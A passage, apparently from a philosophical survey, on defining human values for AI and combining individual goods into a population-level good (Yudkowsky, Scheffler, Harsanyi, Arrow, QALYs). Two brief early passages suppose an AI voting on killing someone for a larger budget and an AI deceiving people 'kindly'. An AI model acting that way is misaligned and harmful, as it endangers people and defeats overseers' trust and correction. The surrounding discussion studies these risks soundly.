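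Dale and Saad conclude that it is better for an AI to change its values too little than too much, because a wrong response to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. They also want human overseers to be able to correct the AI later. Their tentative design is a "parliament" of AIs with different philosophical outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. They suggest testing it with made-up evidence that the human belief that early death is bad has an evolutionary origin that discredits it. The parliament would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If the vote had to be unanimous, a single dissenting member could prevent the killing.

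This is sensible advice about risk, but it doesn't show that our present values are right. It also assumes that doing nothing is usually safe, and Dale and Saad accept that doing nothing is often unsafe on a motorway.

### What humanity would want

Anyone who builds a machine to learn human values from data has to decide what "human values" refers to. In the best-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) thought that a very powerful AI should aim at what humanity would wish for if people were better informed, thought faster, were closer to "the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. He thought the AI should act on these extrapolated wishes only where they agree. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the basic idea with a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. Fred wants the diamond and chooses box A, but you know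 that it's in box B. Giving him box B would go against his decision but get him what he wants.

This is an informed-desire theory for the whole of humanity. Its wording doesn't mention bodily needs, so whether the AI feeds people depends on whether they would want it to. They surely would, so leaving out bodily needs makes little difference in practice. But the proposal still requires deciding which informed version of a person has authority, and doing so for eight billion people. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that the morality people actually have is the detailed morality of their own culture, which gives little reason to expect agreement.

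Even if everyone's wishes did converge, they might converge on something objectionable. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) criticises the proposal for being "volitional all the way down". For example, if an AI concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of some kindly deception, it would deceive us. Yudkowsky didn't treat the details as final. He predicted in his introduction that the paper would be out of date within weeks, and a later note says that it took two days, though the text was still roughly right.

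One alternative is to use evolutionary psychology to define "human values" as whatever preferences about outcomes humans evolved to have as a social species. These include individual wants, such as warm weather and attractive partners, and the compromises that let people live together, such as a sense of fairness. The advantage is that a machine could investigate these values scientifically without first settling disputes in moral philosophy. The theory would also help it predict when people's instincts are likely to misfire.

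The proposal claims only that evolution partially orders possible outcomes, ranking some pairs and leaving others open. Nearly everyone instinctively prefers a world with people to one without. But these instincts don't determine how a society should balance individual freedom against social cohesion, so many complete rankings are compatible with them. An AI could adopt any of these rankings, but not one that puts paperclips above people.

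A partial ordering is a modest aim and probably easier to defend than a complete specification. But evolutionary psychologists would have to learn much more before a machine could use it. The proposal's supporters admit that many hypotheses in the field are still little more than plausible stories.

They also admit that some evolved preferences, such as the liking for sugar and fat, now harm the people who have them. Evolutionary psychology doesn't settle whether a machine should serve the preferences we have or those we would have if we had evolved in a world full of cheap food. They suggest asking what we would want if we knew more and thought faster, and add that we should also imagine ourselves somewhat more evolved. This brings back most of Yudkowsky's proposal in the cases where people most need a definition of their values. Supporters can fairly say that we evolved to reflect on our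 instincts, but that doesn't determine which instincts reflection should overrule.

Critics also object that evolved motives include tribalism and a desire to dominate others. Heylighen agrees about dominance, which he thinks explains much of people's competition for wealth and status. A machine that served everything we evolved to want would serve these motives too. Limiting the definition to what nearly all people share wouldn't exclude them, since favouring one's own group is about as widespread as liking sugar. Schwartz's surveys would be a better basis for excluding them, because people in most countries rate power at or near the bottom. But those surveys record the values people endorse, not the motives they evolved to have.

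One reply is that tribalism has become maladaptive. Our ancestors' groups were small, but some of ours have nuclear weapons, so we should now treat the whole species as a single tribe. This is good advice, but it comes from thinking about what nuclear weapons would do, which requires no knowledge of evolution.

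## Can one person's good be described without reference to other people?

Schwartz traces several values to the needs of groups, but this explains only where the values came from. Other people might also be part of what makes someone's life go well now, in which case a full description of her good would have to mention them. This claim is easy to confuse with weaker ones, because people depend on one another in several ways.

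A newborn dies unless somebody feeds her. Her dependence is causal, since other people provide something she needs. Friendship depends on other people constitutively, meaning that they are part of what it is. If a man's only friend has been pretending to like him, he has no friend, even if he never finds out. And if someone wants his friend to do well for her own sake, he doesn't get part of what he hopes for in the friendship when she is miserable. Other goods depend on a social practice. Nobody can be a doctor or a chess player unless other people have kept up medicine or chess.

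*What Is Group Well-Being?* (Wiland, 2022) shows how easily we could mistake causal dependence for constitutive dependence. Suppose that a worker's good consists of pleasure, knowledge and health, and that her firm's good consists only of making widgets. A plague would be bad for both, because sick people make fewer widgets, even though the two goods have no component in common.

### Friends and survival

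Adults also depend causally on other people. Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton (2010), in *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk*, combined 148 studies that followed 308,849 people for an average of seven and a half years. People with stronger social relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving to the end of a study, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 59%. In a group of 50 people with strong ties and 50 with weak ones, this would mean that when half of the hundred had died, about five more people with strong ties than with weak ones would still be alive.

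The result depended on what the studies measured. The odds of survival were 91% higher for people who scored well on measures combining several aspects of social life. The odds were only 19% higher for people who lived with someone than for people who lived alone, and that difference could have been due to chance.

The World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection (2025), in *From Loneliness to Social Connection*, estimates that loneliness affects one person in six and accounts for about 871,000 deaths a year. The death estimate depends on the assumption that loneliness causes the extra deaths, but the underlying studies are mostly observational. People who are already ill go out less, and poverty can both isolate people and shorten their lives. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues found a similar association regardless of people's initial health, which makes it less likely that illness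 explains everything, but researchers can't adjust for factors they didn't measure.

Experiments avoid this problem, but they test support programmes rather than existing relationships. Smith, Workman and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Psychosocial Support Interventions on Survival in Inpatient and Outpatient Healthcare Settings*, reviewed 106 randomised trials with 40,280 patients. In the 87 trials that reported survival at fixed times, patients who received support had 20% higher odds of survival than those who received only standard care. Only programmes that explicitly encouraged healthy behaviour improved survival. Some of the benefit of having a spouse may likewise come from being told to see a doctor.

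If these associations are even partly causal, the novelist who drops her friends to finish her book may be harming her health as well as her social life. Her ranking would then fail the test of independence in use even if she never skipped a meal. But the evidence doesn't show that friendship is good in itself, because if a pill gave hermits the same protection, we could still ask whether they were missing something good by having no friends.

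### Birdwatchers and dams

The philosopher Joseph Raz argues in the chapter on personal well-being in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that most of what makes a life go well depends on social practices, which he calls "social forms". He thinks people's well-being depends largely on success in the goals that shape their lives, such as a career or a marriage, and that they can have such goals only where shared beliefs and institutions support them. Anyone with good eyesight can look at birds, but on Raz's view a person can be a birdwatcher only in a society that recognises something like birdwatching as a pastime. Wiland borrows a similar example from Rawls. Someone alone in a field can throw a ball, run and swing a piece of wood, but she can't steal a base, because that is possible only in a game of baseball.

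An individualist can accept all this and say that the practice determines what a person is doing, not why it's good for her. Perhaps chess is good for a player because it exercises her mind, and she could get the same benefit from inventing puzzles on a desert island. Somebody must also have been the first to watch birds for pleasure. Raz allowed for new goals that vary or combine existing social forms, so the first birdwatcher may have been a hunter who began watching birds without shooting them. In later lectures he added that some values, such as purely sensual pleasures and the beauty of nature, need no social practice. He also thought that a value can outlast the practice that created it.

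The individualist's reply works better for chess than for medicine. A castaway might find puzzles as absorbing as chess, but part of the good of being a doctor is healing other people, which a castaway can't do.

In *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990), Charles Taylor argues against economists and utilitarians who think that every good is ultimately good for individuals. He accepts this account of a dam, which protects a whole valley but is valuable only because it keeps each household dry. He rejects it for a culture, because a culture makes certain ways of living and feeling possible and so isn't merely a tool for producing them. He also thinks that some goods exist only if people understand them as shared. When two colleagues are on frank and equal terms, for example, part of what they value is that both of them see it that way.

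One reply is that even a good that can't be divided between people is good only because of what it does for each of them. If the last speaker of a language dies, it's hard to say who is worse off afterwards, except perhaps people who might have learned it. I think this reply is right about who benefits. But Taylor is right that we couldn't fully describe the benefit to either colleague without mentioning the other. So even if only individuals have a good, what that good consists of can depend on other people.

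### Another self

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roger Crisp argues that a person's well-being can depend on a friend's without including it, because each person's well-being is about how their own life goes for them. He is responding to Aristotle's view that a friend is "another self" and that a person's well-being is closely bound up with a friend's. If a friend were literally another self, the two friends would be the same person, and there would be no second person's good to include.

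Crisp's reply fits ordinary cases. When a woman's closest friend has a painful operation, the woman may have a bad week, but the pain is the friend's. Being a good friend also seems to require knowing the difference, since it would be odd for a friend to treat the operation mainly as a setback in her own life.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron goes further than Crisp. Wiland quotes his claim that it must be possible to specify the fundamental conditions of a person's well-being "without making essential reference to other individuals", or to groups of them. Haybron worries that a person's good would otherwise be alien to her. But this requirement seems too strict if friendship is a basic good, as it is on Fletcher's list, because friendship essentially involves someone else. A person's friends are hardly alien to her in the way a stranger's opinion of her would be.

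### The sixth-fastest runner

A family or a trade union might also have a good of its own, which its members share in. Wiland distinguishes four views:

- Groups have no well-being, which seems right about people waiting for a Walmart to open.
- A group's well-being is some mathematical function of its members' well-being.
- It depends partly on theirs and partly on other things, such as the group's success in its mission.
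- It doesn't consist in theirs at all, as may be true of a company whose good is profit.

Wiland thinks that different views may be right about different groups. He is more interested in whether a group's well-being can be part of a member's. People benefit when groups they care about do well, but that could be only because they get what they want. To rule this out, he imagines a cross-country race between Arkansas and Brigham Young University (BYU). Each team has seven runners, but only the fastest five count towards its score. Arkansas wins. The teams' sixth-fastest runners finish in the same time, and the BYU runner, who grew up in Arkansas, is as pleased by the result as the Arkansas runner. Wiland finds it plausible that the Arkansas runner still benefits in a way the other doesn't, because her team has done well.

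If she does benefit, it may be because her team won, which is a fact about the team but not necessarily about its well-being. Wiland makes the same point about baseball, where a player's good might depend on being on a team but not on how well off the team is. So I doubt that the race supports his conclusion.

He does convincingly answer the objection that if a professor and her department each benefit from the other's success, their well-being would grow without limit. Suppose a tenth of the department's well-being depends on hers and a tenth of hers depends on the department's. A discovery that makes her 20% better off then makes the department 2% better off, which makes her another 0.2% better off. Each further gain to her is a hundredth of the last, so her total gain stays close to 20%.

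Many philosophers would deny that groups have well-being at all, since they think only conscious beings do. Takahashi's *Group Well-Being and the Consciousness Requirement* proposes weakening that requirement so that groups can have well-being, while keeping some connection with consciousness. Even if this works for unions or universities, humanity as a whole is a less likely candidate. Wiland suggests that a group's well-being and its members' well-being are most likely to depend on each other when the group exists to look after its members and they identify with it. Humanity was not set up to look after people, and few people think of themselves as members of it from day to day.

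### Thirty days after your death

Humanity may matter to individuals whether or not it has a good of its own. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses the title phrase to mean other people's lives continuing after our own deaths. He asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lives, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. He thinks most of us would be horrified and would lose interest in much of what we now do. A cancer researcher, for instance, would have little reason to continue if a cure might take decades and would help people only briefly.

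Some of the horror would be about the early deaths of people we love. To set that grief aside, Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but humanity will end with the people now alive. In the novel, most of them sink into apathy, and even sex loses its appeal. Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities.

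| Activity | What universal infertility would do to it |
| --- | --- |
| Cancer research | remove most of the patients it could help |
| Writing a novel | remove its future readers |
| Keeping up a tradition | remove anyone to hand it on to |
| Relieving severe pain | leave its importance unchanged |
| Friendship | leave it important, though friends might have fewer shared interests |
| Winning at Monopoly | perhaps nothing, since winning never mattered outside the game |

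We know that everyone now alive will die, but hardly anyone regards this as a global emergency. If we would regard universal infertility as one, then in some respects the existence of strangers who haven't been born matters more to us than our own survival. One objection is that the last generation would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler answers that people would still be appalled even if robots could provide all the care needed, which seems right.

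Scheffler also argues that this dependence isn't merely causal. A mineral deficiency might make someone lose confidence in her work, but she wouldn't regard the deficiency as a *reason* to think the work worthless, as she would the end of humanity. Nor would she be satisfied with a drug that made her falsely believe humanity would survive. He concludes that we implicitly think the value of our activities depends on whether people will actually exist in the future, not just on our believing that they will.

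If he is right, the novelist might not think her book worth finishing unless she expected humanity to survive. On the resulting view, as Kauppinen states it in *Flourishing and Finitude*, many activities that give our lives value are pointless unless future generations exist, so we need them in order to flourish.

### Snapping out of it

Susan Wolf replied that we shouldn't treat our first reaction as decisive. According to a review of Scheffler's later book, *Death and the Afterlife*, she accepts that news of humanity's coming end would be disorienting but sees no good reason why people couldn't eventually "snap out of it" and go on creating beauty, gaining wisdom and helping one another. She and Scheffler both discuss Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have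 a point if the end were coming soon after his own death, but Wolf thinks he should do his homework either way.

Wolf's reply is about how people should react, whereas the conjecture is about how they would. Scheffler acknowledges that the conjecture directly supports only a claim about our attitudes, and that we could be mistaken to lose confidence in our activities. He finds it hard to believe that this would be a mistake about cancer research, but is less certain about intellectual work. His evidence about attitudes is also thin, since it comes from a novel and from asking readers to imagine themselves in it.

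Harry Frankfurt objected to Scheffler that people value some things at least partly for their own sake. Oxford University Press' *How the Afterlife Matters*, a set of study questions on Scheffler's book, lists music, friendship and creative activity as Frankfurt's examples. A string quartet would sound the same even to its last audience. Scheffler might answer that we value music as part of a whole life, which we think of as having a place in a longer human history. That may be true of composing a symphony, but it is much less plausible for humming in the bath.

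Frankfurt also suggested that we may want humanity to continue simply because natural selection gave us that desire. But Scheffler points out in the lectures that this wouldn't make the desire less genuine.

Niko Kolodny's best-known objection is to another part of the book, where Scheffler argues that our values depend on our own deaths as well as on other people's survival. Scheffler thinks that love, work and achievement matter as they do partly because our time is limited. If so, their importance depends on the biological fact that human bodies wear out. Kolodny replied that even immortals could miss a chance that comes only once, and regret it for ever. An immortal who failed to visit her dying dog would have lost something that extra time could not restore. So limited opportunities may be enough to make choices matter, even for people who never die.

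The philosopher Mark Johnston raised a different problem in a review for Boston Review. Humanity will end eventually, so there will be a last generation. If the value of each generation's lives depended entirely on the value of the next generation's, the last generation's lives would have no value, and neither would their parents' lives or ours. But this follows only if the dependence is total. If a tenth of the value of each generation's lives depended on the next, the last generation would lose a tenth and their parents a hundredth. And if our projects require only that later people exist, the problem doesn't arise in this form, because every generation except the last has successors.

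### How many other people?

The number of other people someone's good requires varies a great deal. A friendship requires one other person, and a chess club a few. Medicine requires many more, including teachers, researchers and patients. But a doctor's good doesn't depend on everyone around her flourishing, since her work requires some people to be ill.

*The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* distinguishes supporting a species' survival and functioning from promoting the total welfare of its members. The same distinction applies to future generations. Scheffler's two scenarios test only whether the survival of our species matters to us, since humanity ends in both. To test whether its flourishing matters, we would have to imagine that people survive for another million years but nearly all live badly. Scheffler says in the lectures that most of us hope later generations will share our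 most important values. In his replies to critics, he accepts that we might react differently if we expected those generations to be irredeemably depraved.

If a researcher's goal is to end malaria everywhere, making whole populations healthier is part of that goal. The novelist needs only some later readers with enough food and leisure to open a book, and she could have them even in a century when most people had neither.

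## Can the good of a population be calculated from individual values?

Even if we can describe each person's good separately, anyone who wants a whole population to flourish has to combine the descriptions. Utilitarians combine them by adding. If they are right, a goal for the population consists only of the good of its members, and someone who knew exactly what was good for each person could calculate that goal.

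### Harsanyi's theorem

Bentham told his readers to add up everyone's good and bad, but gave no reason for adding in particular. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supplied one, using assumptions that don't mention addition. They concern lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. As Greaves states them in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, for a fixed group of people, they are roughly these:

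1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries from better to worse for her obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking, which says what is better or worse with everyone taken into account, obeys them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

The axioms of expected utility theory mostly require consistency. For example, if tea is better for me than coffee, then a coin toss between tea and water is better for me than a coin toss between coffee and water. When a ranking of lotteries like these obeys the axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that a better lottery always has a higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by probability. Harsanyi took the rankings to be preferences, while Greaves takes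 them to be about what is good for people, but the mathematics is the same.

The theorem concludes that the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the individual utilities,

V = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where u₁ is the first person's utility and the weights, a₁ and so on, are all positive.

To see why, suppose that policy A would give Ines a utility of 10 and Omar a utility of 1, and policy B would give them 5 each. If we toss a coin to choose the policy, Ines's expected utility is 7.5 and Omar's is 3. The third assumption implies that the coin toss is as good overall as a policy certain to give them 7.5 and 3. The second implies that the overall value of the coin toss is halfway between the values of A and B. So the outcome (7.5, 3) must be halfway in value between (10, 1) and (5, 5), and the same reasoning applies to every other mixture of outcomes. Only a weighted sum meets this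 condition, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption in 1967 on grounds of fairness. In one version of his objection, two patients need the same kidney, and it would be equally good to give it to either of them. Harsanyi's assumptions imply that tossing a coin is no better than simply giving the kidney to the first patient, although the coin toss seems fairer. A defender can answer that being denied a chance is itself bad for the second patient, so the description of the outcomes left out a harm. This answer preserves the theorem only by counting unfairness as part of what is bad for a person.

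### Omar's other scale

If Ines and Omar have equal weights, A beats B by 11 to 10. But the scale of Omar's numbers is arbitrary. We set his worst possible outcome at 0 and his best at 10. He is indifferent between B and an even chance of the best or the worst, so B gets 5. He is indifferent between A and a 10% chance of the best with a 90% chance of the worst, so A gets 1. If we had set his best outcome at 20 instead, A would get 2 and B would get 10. Omar's preferences, including those between gambles, would be the same, but B would win by 15 to 12.

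So Ines's and Omar's preferences don't determine which policy is better for the two of them together. We could keep the old scale and double Omar's weight instead, but neither person's preferences justify doing so. Greaves accepts this criticism and concludes that the theorem supports at most a weighted version of utilitarianism, not the usual version in which everyone's well-being counts equally.

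To choose the weights, we have to compare how much different people stand to gain. One suggestion is to rate each person's outcomes from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best. But if Ines barely cares what happens and Omar cares desperately, this gives her wishes as much influence as his. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparisons between people against the many economists who reject them, and draws on F. Y. Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If the smallest improvement a person can notice counts the same for everyone, we can compare people by counting increments. However, a person who noticed finer differences in her own mood would then count for more.

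In later work, Harsanyi answered that we imagine being in another person's position, with her tastes and upbringing, and assume that people's basic psychological reactions are much alike. Most of us seem to do this. We assume that hunger is about as bad for a stranger as for us, partly because strangers have bodies like ours. We are therefore using human biology as evidence for the weights, even if hunger matters only because of how bad it is for the hungry person.

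T. M. Scanlon argued in 1975 that needs matter more directly. He described a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denied that the man's claim on other people for help with the monument is as strong as a claim for help in getting enough to eat. If that is right, a government should give weight to the man's need for food, which he ranks below the monument. The content of the goal for the population then depends on needs, even though the content of the man's own values doesn't.

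### Is utility well-being?

Sen and John Weymark raised another doubt about Harsanyi's theorem. Utilitarians want to maximise the sum of well-being, but the theorem is about the sum of utilities, which Harsanyi derived from how people rank lotteries. A higher utility always means a better outcome for the person, but twice the gain in utility isn't necessarily twice the gain in well-being.

Suppose we could measure well-being independently, and everyone's utility turned out to be the square root of their well-being. Compare these two outcomes.

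| Outcome | Well-being of each person | Total well-being | Utility of each person | Total utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 and 0 | 10 |
| Equal | 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 and 6 | 12 |

A utilitarian would choose the unequal outcome, but Harsanyi's formula with equal weights favours the equal one. The formula gives priority to the well-being of the worse off, which utilitarians reject. So Harsanyi would have shown that we should add something up, but not that it should be well-being.

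Greaves replies that nobody had a precise, independent measure of well-being before economists developed the theory of choice under risk. Until then, she argues, words like "well-being" could have referred to any of several scales. Harsanyi proposed one way to make them precise, and she thinks the dispute over whether his utilities are "really" well-being is a "semantic storm in a teacup". Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, agreed that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but was not satisfied by John Broome and Mathias Risse's defence of Harsanyi, which was based on that feature.

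We sometimes have a rough measure of well-being that doesn't involve gambling, although Greaves is right that it's hard to say what a well-being of exactly 36 would be. Twenty equally happy years, for example, seem twice as good as ten. A cautious person might still prefer ten certain years to an even chance of twenty-five years or immediate death. On Harsanyi's scale, her preference means that ten years are more than half as good for her as twenty-five. Someone who measures well-being by counting years would say that ten years are less than half as good, and that she chooses them because she dislikes risk. The two measures can lead to different policies, so choosing between them matters in practice even if the disagreement is about the meaning of a word.

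### Clinic, library, playground

Harsanyi's theorem needs to know how people rank gambles. In a vote, people usually say only which options they prefer, and then combining their views is harder still. Suppose three villagers rank three projects like this:

- first villager: clinic, library, playground
- second villager: library, playground, clinic
- third villager: playground, clinic, library

The villagers prefer the clinic to the library, the library to the playground, and the playground to the clinic, each by two votes to one. Whatever they build, a majority would rather have something else. Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785.

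In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that it isn't peculiar to majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he asked for a procedure that meets five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
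- No single person's strict preferences always become the group's.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions if there are more than two options. A points system, for example, violates the last one. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. A first place earns four points, a second three, a third two and a last one. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter now moves B to the bottom of her list, A wins by 10 to 9, although each voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

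Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result holds even if people also report how strongly they prefer each option, unless we can compare the strength of different people's preferences. Harsanyi's weights required the same comparison. Asking people to grade the options "good" or "terrible" instead of ranking them avoids Arrow's result, but a similar impossibility arises if each person has a different standard for "good". Engineers also have to combine people's preferences when they train a single reward model, a program that scores a machine's outputs, on many people's comparisons.

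Arrow's theorem shows that we can't derive a group ranking from individual rankings alone without giving up a condition that looks reasonable. It doesn't show that a population has no good. The easiest condition to give up may be that the method must work for every possible set of individual rankings. If people disagree only about how much to spend on a clinic, and each likes a budget less the further it is from her favourite, majority voting works with any odd number of voters and picks the median of their favourite budgets. But when people also want libraries and playgrounds, their disagreements rarely fit on a single scale.

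### Who gets how much

Even if we can compare people's well-being and want flourishing to be widespread, we still have to decide what widespread flourishing means. Imagine three policies for a population of four.

| Policy | Levels of well-being | Total | Sum of square roots | People at 9 or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concentrated | 36, 1, 1, 1 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| Even | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 | 11.3 | 0 |
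| Threshold | 9, 9, 9, 1 | 28 | 10 | 3 |

A utilitarian chooses the concentrated policy because it has the highest total. A prioritarian thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to express this is to add up square roots, so that going from 1 to 4 counts as much as going from 9 to 16. This method favours the even policy. If flourishing means reaching a level of 9, and we want as many people as possible to flourish, the threshold policy is best.

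The threshold policy is harsh on one person, who gets seven points less than under the even policy so that each of the others can get one point more. Someone who cares about a sufficient minimum can avoid this by adding up how far people fall short of 9. The total shortfall is 4 points under the even policy and 8 under the threshold policy, so the even policy is better by this measure. All three policies fail Nussbaum's requirement that every citizen be above the threshold.

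Harsanyi and Rawls both tried to settle this by asking what we would choose if we didn't know which person we would be. Harsanyi assumed that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility, so if the levels in the table are utilities, she would pick the concentrated policy for its average of 9.75. Rawls thought she would guard against the worst outcome, which favours the even policy, though he applied this rule to goods such as income and opportunities rather than to well-being itself. The rule is extremely cautious, because it forbids lowering the worst-off person from 8 to 7.9 however much everyone else would gain. But the concentrated policy would give her a three-in-four chance of a level of 1, and many people would refuse that gamble.

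The four people's values might not include any view about which policy is best. If they do include views about fairness, those views may conflict, and we would have to combine them too.

### A hundred people or three hundred

Harsanyi's theorem applies to a fixed population, but many policies affect how many people will ever live. A population of 300 people at welfare level 4 has a higher total than one of 100 people at level 10 (1,200 against 1,000), but a lower average.

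Both rules have well-known problems. If only the total matters, 20,000 people at level 0.1, whose lives are barely worth living, are better than the original 100. Parfit called this sort of result the repugnant conclusion. If only the average matters, adding a happy person to a slightly happier population makes things worse. It would also be an improvement to add people in torment at −9 to a population where everyone is at −10.

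The choice of zero on the scale also matters when population size varies. With a fixed population, subtracting two points from everyone doesn't change how the options rank, because every total falls by the same amount. But if the options are 100 people at level 10 and 300 at level 4, the subtraction reverses the ranking. The larger population's total falls from 1,200 to 600, while the smaller's falls from 1,000 to 800. Comparing totals therefore makes sense only if zero has a definite meaning, such as the level at which a life stops being worth living. We can't find that level from people's rankings of policies or of gambles within their own lives, and people who might never exist have no preferences to consult. Scheffler's idea that our own activities depend on there being later generations doesn't help much, because it doesn't settle how many people those generations should contain.

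### Tiny risks

A population-level goal requires decisions that individual values leave open. In public health, a measure can matter a great deal to a population even though it hardly seems to matter to anyone in it. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called this the prevention paradox in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*.

A large number of people at low risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Rose illustrated this with figures on Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 51% of the affected babies because they had 78% of all babies. Mothers of 40 or over had at least eighteen times the risk, but only 13% of the affected babies. Rose also calculated that lowering everybody's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure, though most people would have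 been all right without the change, at least for many years.

*Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks* (Kelleher, 2013) gives a simpler case. Each of 300 million people has a 2-in-10-million chance of dying from some disease, and a preventive measure would halve it. Nobody has much reason to care about a change of 1 in 10 million, the risk Americans run on an average car trip. But across all 300 million people, the measure should prevent about 30 deaths.

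Adding up the tiny benefits gives the right answer, so this example isn't evidence that a population has a good separate from its members' good. But it shows how easily we could miss the benefit by asking people one at a time. If everyone sensibly treats so small a risk as zero, their answers add up to zero, even though thirty people will die.

We can also miss the cause of a disease by studying individuals within one population. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, comparing sick people with healthy people would lead us to think that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because the only differences we could find would be in susceptibility. We would have to compare populations to discover that smoking was harming nearly everyone. So even a person who cares only about her own health may need evidence about populations to learn what is good for her.

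Small benefits can also make small harms hard to notice. Rose cites a World Health Organization trial in which clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol, seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in a thousand each year.

People find Rose's reasoning hard to accept even when they know it well. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, John recalls an epidemiologist who gave a stirring talk about it and then complained that the police had fined a friend for driving just over 80 instead of going after boy racers. John thinks this reluctance is more than a miscalculation, because we have reason both to improve the health of the whole population and to help the people at greatest risk, and sometimes we can't do both.

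The two aims don't always conflict. Doyle, Furey and Flowers (2006) revisited Rose's paper after twenty years and found that measures aimed at individuals had done little to protect the most deprived communities, whereas changes in social norms could benefit them most.

### A year in a wheelchair

Health services often combine such benefits using quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. To find the value of a year with some illness, researchers may ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with it. If the answer is eight, each year with the illness counts as 0.8, and a treatment that gives a patient ten more years in that condition produces 8 QALYs. A health service with a fixed budget can try to produce as many QALYs as possible.

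QALYs deal with the problem of Omar's scale by fixing the value of a year in full health at 1 for everybody, however much or little they enjoy it. The weights come from preferences, but only preferences about health and length of life. If an operation would save the novelist's life but leave her unable to write, the calculation includes the loss of her book only to the extent that the questionnaire counts being unable to write as poor health.

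The main objection concerns disability. Suppose two women will die without treatment and will each live twenty more years with it. One uses a wheelchair, and the questionnaire gives her years a weight of 0.7. Saving her produces 14 QALYs, compared with 20 for the other woman. If the service can treat only one of them, maximizing QALYs means choosing the woman who can walk. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy in 1987, because a person who has already been unlucky enough to become disabled is then less likely to be saved. The disability paradox also casts doubt on the weights, since they often come from members of the public imagining a disability.

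Raising the weight to 1 would remove the discrimination between the two women. But preventing someone from becoming paralysed would then produce no QALYs, and most people, including many wheelchair users, think that prevention is worth paying for. Another proposal is to count every added year of life equally and use the weights only when a treatment improves someone's health. Under that rule, a drug that adds ten years of severe pain is as good as one that adds ten healthy years. The difficulty seems to be that a single number is used to measure both how much a treatment helps a patient and how strong her claim is to be kept alive. The two women have equally strong claims to be saved, whether or not using a wheelchair makes life worse.

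### Nobody is compensated

Rawls and Nozick objected to adding up benefits on more general grounds. A woman who goes to the dentist accepts pain today to avoid more pain later, and she is the one who benefits. Rawls complained in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarians apply the same reasoning to society, as if one person's gain could make up for another's loss. He wrote that they do not "take seriously the distinction between persons". Nozick added in 1974 that society consists only of different people, with no social entity that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good. If we use one person to benefit others, nobody compensates that person.

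A utilitarian can agree that people are separate. Harsanyi's theorem starts with a separate ranking for each individual rather than treating society as one big person, and it doesn't assume that a gain to Omar compensates Ines for her loss. The utilitarian claims only that the gain can matter more than the loss. Anyone who makes policy for many people has to make judgments like this, because almost every policy leaves somebody worse off than they might have been. Giving everyone's well-being equal weight is one way to take each person seriously.

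Rawls and Nozick could reply that this allows too much, because curing enough people's mild headaches would be better than preventing a death. Many philosophers who reject this result compare people's claims in pairs instead of adding them up. As Kelleher explains, the dying person has a stronger claim than any single headache sufferer, and so should get the help however many people have headaches.

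Comparing claims in pairs becomes difficult when the benefits are reductions in risk. In an example from Norman Daniels, Alice will die unless she gets all five of the available tablets. Five other people each have a 1-in-5 chance of dying, which a single tablet would eliminate. We would expect to save one life either way, but Daniels thinks we have a stronger obligation to save Alice because her risk is much greater than anyone else's.

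If we apply his reasoning to Kelleher's 300 million people, a single patient who needs dialysis should come before the preventive measure, because nobody else loses more than a 1-in-10-million chance of survival if we treat her. But about thirty of the others will die of the disease as a result, and each of them loses as much as she would have. Not knowing who they are doesn't seem to make their deaths less bad. Kelleher concludes that the case for prevention is no weaker because each individual's risk is tiny.

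The patient's claim is as strong as that of any one of the thirty. To conclude that we should save the thirty, we have to accept that the number of people matters, at least when their claims are equally strong. Many opponents of utilitarianism accept this, so they too add up lives, though they don't add up headaches.

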